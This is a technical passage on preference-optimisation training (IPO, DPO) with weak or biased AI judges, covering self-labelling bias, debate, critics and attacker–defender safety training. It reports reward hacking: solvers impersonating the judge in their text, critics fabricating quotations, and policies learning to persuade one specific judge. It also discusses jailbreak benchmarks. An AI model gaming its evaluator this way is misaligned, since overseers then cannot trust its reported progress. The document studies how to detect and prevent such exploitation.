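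Judging a response tends to be easier than writing one when the response can be checked one property at a time, such as its word limit, its format or whether its solution satisfies an equation. Judging is no easier when both tasks require a fact the model lacks. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will write that date and then approve it. Running code or looking up a source can correct such errors, but both use information from outside the model.

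### Several rounds with a biased judge

Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and people find them equally good. When the model judges its own answers, it prefers the long one with 60% probability. With soft labels and τ = 0.1, the optimal gap between long and short under IPO is 1 nat. The table shows the result if each round reaches this optimum, first with a fixed reference and then with the previous round's policy as the reference.

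| Round | Long answers, fixed reference | Long answers, updated reference | Judge's estimate of the second policy's win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 52.3% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 53.8% |
| 3 | 73% | 95% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 73% | 98% | 54.8% |

The judge's bias is the same in every round, but its effects add up when the reference is updated. The judge's labels show steady progress, although people would put the win rate at 50% throughout. Hard labels, which record only that the judge prefers the long answer, make the problem worse. The target is then 5 nats, and even with a fixed reference the first round makes 99% of answers long.

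Real responses can keep getting longer. Suppose their lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and that every 50 extra tokens raise the judge's preference by ten percentage points. At τ = 0.1, each round with an updated reference adds about 50 tokens to the mean, taking it from 200 to 250, 300 and 350. With a fixed reference, the mean stops at 250.

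Growing bias therefore steadily changes some feature of the responses and widens the gap between the model's estimate of its progress and an outside one. Collapse makes the responses less varied. In the example, the chance that two sampled answers are of the same type rises from 50% to 96% over four rounds with an updated reference. In a real run, a developer could track how often two samples for the same prompt are nearly identical.

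As the samples become more alike, the labels depend on smaller differences in score. The pairing rule of Garg and colleagues gives a pair scored 0.501 and 0.500 the same hard label as a pair scored 0.67 and 0.35. Soft labels reduce this problem because their targets are near zero for near-ties. Pairs of identical responses have no gradient under IPO, so they also stop keeping the policy near its reference.

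Most of the runs described here were short and used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how long self-labelling keeps working in larger models. The failures came early, with SPIN falling below its starting score on GSM8K in the second round and self-assigned scores out of five making both of Garg and colleagues' models worse in the first round. A developer with only a few hundred human labels should therefore hold some back, first to test how well the model judges its own responses and then to check the policy after every round.

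## Running and judging online training with a weak judge

In offline training, a judge's mistakes are limited to a fixed set of pairs. In online training, the policy keeps generating new responses, and each update makes the ones that the judge overrates more common. An unchanged judge that is right on 80% of pairs at the start can end up wrong on half of the pairs generated later.

### How a consistent error spreads

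Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are misleading, meaning convincing but wrong. An expert would always prefer a correct response, but the judge prefers the misleading one 90% of the time. On all other pairs, the judge errs 20% of the time. With soft labels and τ = 0.1, IPO's target for the increase in the log-odds of a misleading response over a correct one is (2 × 0.9 − 1)/(2τ), or 4 nats. The odds of a misleading response therefore rise 55-fold, and its share goes from 1% to 36%. If the developer then makes this policy the new reference and trains again, the share reaches 97%.

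| Stage | Misleading responses | Judge's error rate on the policy's own pairs | Win rate against the starting policy, by the judge | The same, by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 21% | 50% | 50% |
| After training | 36% | 52% | 64% | 33% |
| After training with an updated reference | 97% | 24% | 88% | 2% |

(The win rates leave out any improvement within each kind of response.)

IPO's bounded target does help, because DPO's optimal gap for the same soft labels is 22 nats, which would make practically every response misleading in the first stage. With a fixed reference, IPO also keeps very rare faults rare. A fault that starts at one in a million responses would rise only to about one in 18,000. But the bound applies equally to good and bad preferences. If the judge makes the same mistake on many prompts, the resulting pairs all push the shared parameters in the same direction.

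The error rate in the third column falls back to 24% in the last row because almost every pair now consists of two misleading responses. Auditing only these pairs would suggest that the judge had recovered. Comparing the policy's responses with the starting policy's reveals the problem, because the judge and the expert disagree completely on those comparisons.

### Debaters trained on a judge's confidence

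One way to help a weak judge is to show it arguments for both sides, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 and called debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a variant of DPO to train a model to debate this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

Each question was about a short story and had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. Two copies of a Llama 3 8B model each defended one answer. They could read the story, but the judge saw only the parts of it they quoted. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a reply. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gave its confidence in each answer. Before fine-tuning, the judge was overconfident and agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, so Arnesen and colleagues first trained it on human judgements of earlier debates.

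To build preference pairs, they had one debater write two alternative speeches at each turn and continued the debate separately from each. The reward r for a speech is the judge's average final confidence in that debater's side, over all the continuations. The usual DPO loss would record only which speech earned more. Theirs fits σ(τh) to a soft label,

σ(γ[r(y) − r(y′)]),

and adds a small term for imitating the better speech. Without that term, the loss is lowest at h = γ[r(y) − r(y′)]/τ. With their settings of γ = 7 and τ = 0.5, a speech that leaves the judge 60% confident has a target 1.4 nats above one that leaves it 50% confident, and no target can exceed 14 nats. Every pair therefore has a finite target, as in IPO, even though the loss is logistic. An IPO loss with the target [r(y) − r(y′)]/(2τ) would have the same targets at a τ of about 0.036.

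Arnesen and colleagues also tried the log-odds or the logarithm of the confidence as the reward. The resulting debaters won only 42% and 41% of debates, respectively, against the debater trained on the plain confidence. This fits the argument for IPO against the log-odds scale, but the margin is modest.

The training was only partly online. Each of its two rounds added 7,512 pairs from the current model and then retrained the fine-tuned starting model on all the pairs so far. The debaters' win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers. When the researchers instead trained a model to argue for an assigned answer with no opponent, the judge accepted its answer 50% of the time instead of 36%, but became no more accurate.

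Most of the benefit of debate over a single advocate seems to come from showing the judge evidence for both answers. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single advocate, 75% when it read two independent cases, one for each answer, and 77% with a debate. It was equally accurate with one-turn debates, which leave no chance to reply, and two-turn debates. A developer could therefore start with two independent cases, which are simpler to produce than a debate.

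The most useful result for monitoring a run comes from a second judge, GPT-4o, that was not used in training. Across checkpoints, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the lone advocates, which had apparently learned to persuade the training judge in particular.

### A critic for a judge weaker than the policy

In the reading task, the judge lacked information but not necessarily ability. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a judge that was less capable than the policy. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge could solve 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

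The study compared three formats, in which the judge saw only a solution, a solution and a critique, or a solution, a critique and the solver's rebuttal. One model learned to play both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. Training used a proprietary reinforcement learning algorithm instead of IPO, so the results are evidence about the judging format but not about the preference loss.

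Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead of its accuracy:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and FP count the correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN count the correct and wrong ones that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its MCC is 0.60. If the policy learns to be more persuasive, and the judge then accepts 98% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones, accuracy drops only to 78.5%, but MCC falls to 0.32. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, although the policy solves no more problems.

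| Judge | What it sees | MCC during training | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Solution | Falls steadily | Peaks at 72.6%, then falls |
| Standard | Solution and critique | Stable for much longer | Peaks at 74.7% and stays there |
| Weakened | Solution | Falls fastest | Lowest of the three with this judge |
| Weakened | Solution and critique | Falls more slowly | In between |
| Weakened | Solution, critique and rebuttal | Falls most slowly | Almost matches the standard judge with a critique |

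Training with an answer checker instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so the critique closed about 45% of the gap to that score. The weakened judge had no hidden reasoning and wrote verdicts of fewer than fifty words. With the standard judge, adding a rebuttal did not help further.

Without a critic, solvers learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

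Slower training could explain some of the delay in exploitation in the debate runs, making debate look more stable than it is. These runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

Critics can also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, they wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. Telling the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward favoured attacking every solution. With the weakened judge, critics fabricated quotations. Kenton and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised the solver's accuracy but the critic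 misled the judge with spurious objections. Anyone training a critic therefore has to check whether the judge makes fewer errors with the critique than without it.

Debate could also supply labels for IPO. If two solutions to the same problem receive vote shares r and r′, each after its own critique, setting p to ½ + (r − r′)/2 gives an IPO target of (r − r′)/(2τ). If the solutions receive six and three of eight votes and τ = 0.1, the target is 1.9 nats. Kenton and colleagues did not test this conversion.

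### Training an attacker and a defender together

A policy may also need training on prompts that it would rarely see otherwise. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trained two models at once, an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning, and tries to make the defender mistake one kind for the other. The defender answers the rewritten request, and should help if it is harmless or redirect to safe information if it is harmful.

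The attacker is rewarded when the defender fully answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. If its reward were the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker could win by provoking gibberish. A separate check rejects rewrites that change the meaning of the request. The two models share no parameters, because a model that can write attacks on demand would be unsafe as a defender.

Paulus and colleagues chose pairwise judgements because safety has no reference answers to check against, violations are partly subjective, and a judge's scores for single responses are inconsistent across contexts. A relative judgement only has to rank the two responses correctly. In the judge prompt they print, the judge still scores each response from 0 to 10, but it sees both before scoring either.

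The main version of the system uses the DPO loss, and an alternative replaces it with IPO's squared loss. Paulus and colleagues call the alternative IPO-MD, but neither version samples from the mixture of policy and reference described earlier. Both sample from a moving average of the policy's weights, with a decay rate of 0.95. By the usual meaning of that term, the average lags the policy by about 19 updates, and the starting model's share in it falls to 0.6% after 100 updates. This smooths recent changes but does not keep the samples close to the reference. (Read literally, the printed formula gives the newest weights a share of 95%, which would leave almost no lag.)

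The paper also gives two versions of the squared loss. With τ set to 0.1, as in the experiments, one version has a target of 5 nats for h. The other multiplies h by τ without rescaling the target, so h would have to reach 50 nats to meet it. Anyone reproducing the results should check which version the code uses.

All results in the table are in per cent. The first three columns give the share of harmful prompts that succeeded in each of three collections, so lower is better. The last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered and its ArenaHard score. Self-RedTeam is an earlier method in which one model plays both roles.

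| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| DPO version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| IPO version | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 91.6 | 64.4 |
| GRPO version | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 93.6 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
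| Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| DPO version | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |
| IPO version | 9.6 | 6.3 | 43.3 | 78.8 | 39.2 |
| GRPO version | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 45.6 | 20.7 |

The DPO and IPO versions performed similarly, and both made the models much safer on most tests. With Llama, the IPO version answered nine percentage points more of the harmless requests than the DPO version, but the tables give only one figure per method and no spread between seeds. The GRPO version, which learns from scores for single responses, looks safest with Llama if harmless requests are ignored, but it left more than half of them unanswered. ArenaHard should also be used alongside a second measure, because the IPO version of Qwen gained nine points on ArenaHard but less than one on AlpacaEval 2.

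Paulus and colleagues tested the design choices on the DPO version with Qwen. Scoring responses one at a time raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 4.7% to 14.1%, and sampling from the current policy instead of the moving average raised it to 19.9%. Keeping the attacker fixed barely changed the rate on HarmBench but doubled it on WildJailbreak. Scoring responses one at a time and using a smaller judge both gave higher but misleading rewards during training, which they attribute to possible exploitation of the judge. With GRPO, however, sampling from a moving average made safety much worse, so it does not suit every online method.

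The advantage of pairwise judging did not hold in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge had to choose between two solutions than when it judged one at a time. This may be because the judge had to pick a winner even when both solutions were correct or both were wrong. If a solver is right 70% of the time, at least 58% of pairs are of this kind, and the judge has to choose on some other ground, such as presentation. Responses to a safety prompt usually differ in quality by degrees, so the choice carries more information. A soft label close to one half for equally correct solutions would reduce the problem if the judge can recognise such ties.

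### A procedure for an online run

The numbers below suit a moderate-sized run with one judge and a limited supply of stronger labels from experts or a much better model.

1. **Measure the judge on the policy's own responses.** Have the stronger source label about 400 pairs from the starting policy, and show the judge each pair in both orders. Then do a short pilot run and compare the pilot's responses with the starting policy's. The impersonation that Kenton and colleagues found developed during training, so an audit of the starting policy alone could easily have missed it.

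2. **Set τ and α.** Suppose the pilot reveals a misleading kind of response that the judge prefers with probability q. Training to IPO's optimum multiplies its odds by e^((q − ½)/τ). To keep a kind that starts at 1% below 5% when q is 90%, the factor must stay below 5.2, so τ must be at least 0.24. This also cuts the targets for real improvements by more than half compared with τ = 0.1, which is the conflict that Ye and colleagues found with weak judges. Keep the reference fixed. Start with an α of 0, and try 0.125 or 0.25 only if training is unstable, because mixing does little to make the final policy more conservative.

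3. **Choose the confidence weights.** Use the labels from step 1 to check whether the judge's confidence matches its accuracy, and convert it into soft targets or weights accordingly. If you keep only the most confident labels, choose the share separately for each judge. Ye and colleagues kept the top 15% for a small model, but for hurried human annotators the best of the five shares they tried was 30%. Check the calibration again during training, since the judge may be most confident about the very responses that exploit it.

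4. **Relabel a random sample at fixed intervals.** Ten audits of 400 pairs take 4,000 stronger labels, compared with the 960,000 automatic ones in Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation runs. In each audit, take half the pairs from the current policy and set the current policy against the starting one in the other half. With 200 pairs of each sort, a fall in agreement from 80% to 70% is 2.3 standard errors. Between audits, a second automatic judge from another model family can give a cheap early warning.

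5. **Set the stopping rules before training starts.** Stop if the policy's win rate against the starting policy, as judged by the stronger source, stays below its earlier best for two audits in a row. Also stop if the stronger source's agreement with the judge falls by ten points, or if responses start to address the judge. Add limits on KL divergence and average length. Then return to the checkpoint that did best in the audits.

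Requiring two audits for the first rule guards against false alarms. If ten independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The rule would also have caught the slow decline in Ye and colleagues' IPO runs, where accuracy was highest after the first of four rounds. With an accurate audit after each round, the rule would have stopped training after the third round and kept the policy from the first.

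If the audit labels are also used to retrain the judge, some should be held out to test the new version. Rewards from the old and new versions are not comparable.

### Judging the finished model

The final evaluator should come from a different model family than the judge and should not have been used to choose the checkpoint. Paulus and colleagues trained with Qwen and Llama judges and measured safety with GPT-4o. A program is an even better evaluator when answers can be checked automatically, as in mathematics.

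A judge that a model has learned to exploit can give high scores on new test prompts as well as training prompts, so only a different evaluator will expose the exploitation. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

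The test prompts should also differ in kind from the training prompts. The attacker–defender runs started from requests in the WildJailbreak dataset. With Llama, the IPO version cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 58.6% to 6.3% on that dataset's tests, but only from 49.3% to 43.3% on DAN. Fixed prompts can also make a model look safer than it is. HarmBench's fixed adversarial prompts succeeded 4.7% of the time against the IPO version of Qwen, but the rate rose to between 8% and 30% when automated tools adapted their prompts to the model.

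The evaluation should separately check whether longer responses explain the policy's gains. Suppose a policy's responses have become 40% longer and it wins 62% of comparisons with the starting model, but only 51% of those in which the two responses differ in length by less than 10%. Length, or something correlated with it, then accounts for most of the apparent gain. A length-controlled win rate makes a similar correction using all the comparisons. Reading some of the longest responses will show whether the additional text is useful.

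Several seeds are necessary because online runs vary in their samples as well as their updates. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two methods with three seeds each has a standard error of 1.6 points. With that much variation, debate's lead of about 2 points in peak accuracy would not be convincing. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.9% probability that debate was better, but acknowledge that the calculation is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate's steadier accuracy later in training is the stronger result.

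The last comparison is with offline training on labels from the same judge, and it takes two runs. In the first, the judge labels as many pairs from the starting policy as the online run used, and τ is tuned separately. This shows whether sampling from the changing policy was worth the extra computation. The second repeats Tang and colleagues' test by training a fresh copy of the starting model on the online run's pairs and labels in shuffled order. The independent evaluator then scores all three policies at similar KL divergences. If the online policy leads only according to the judge that trained it, the extra sampling has mainly taught it to exploit that judge.
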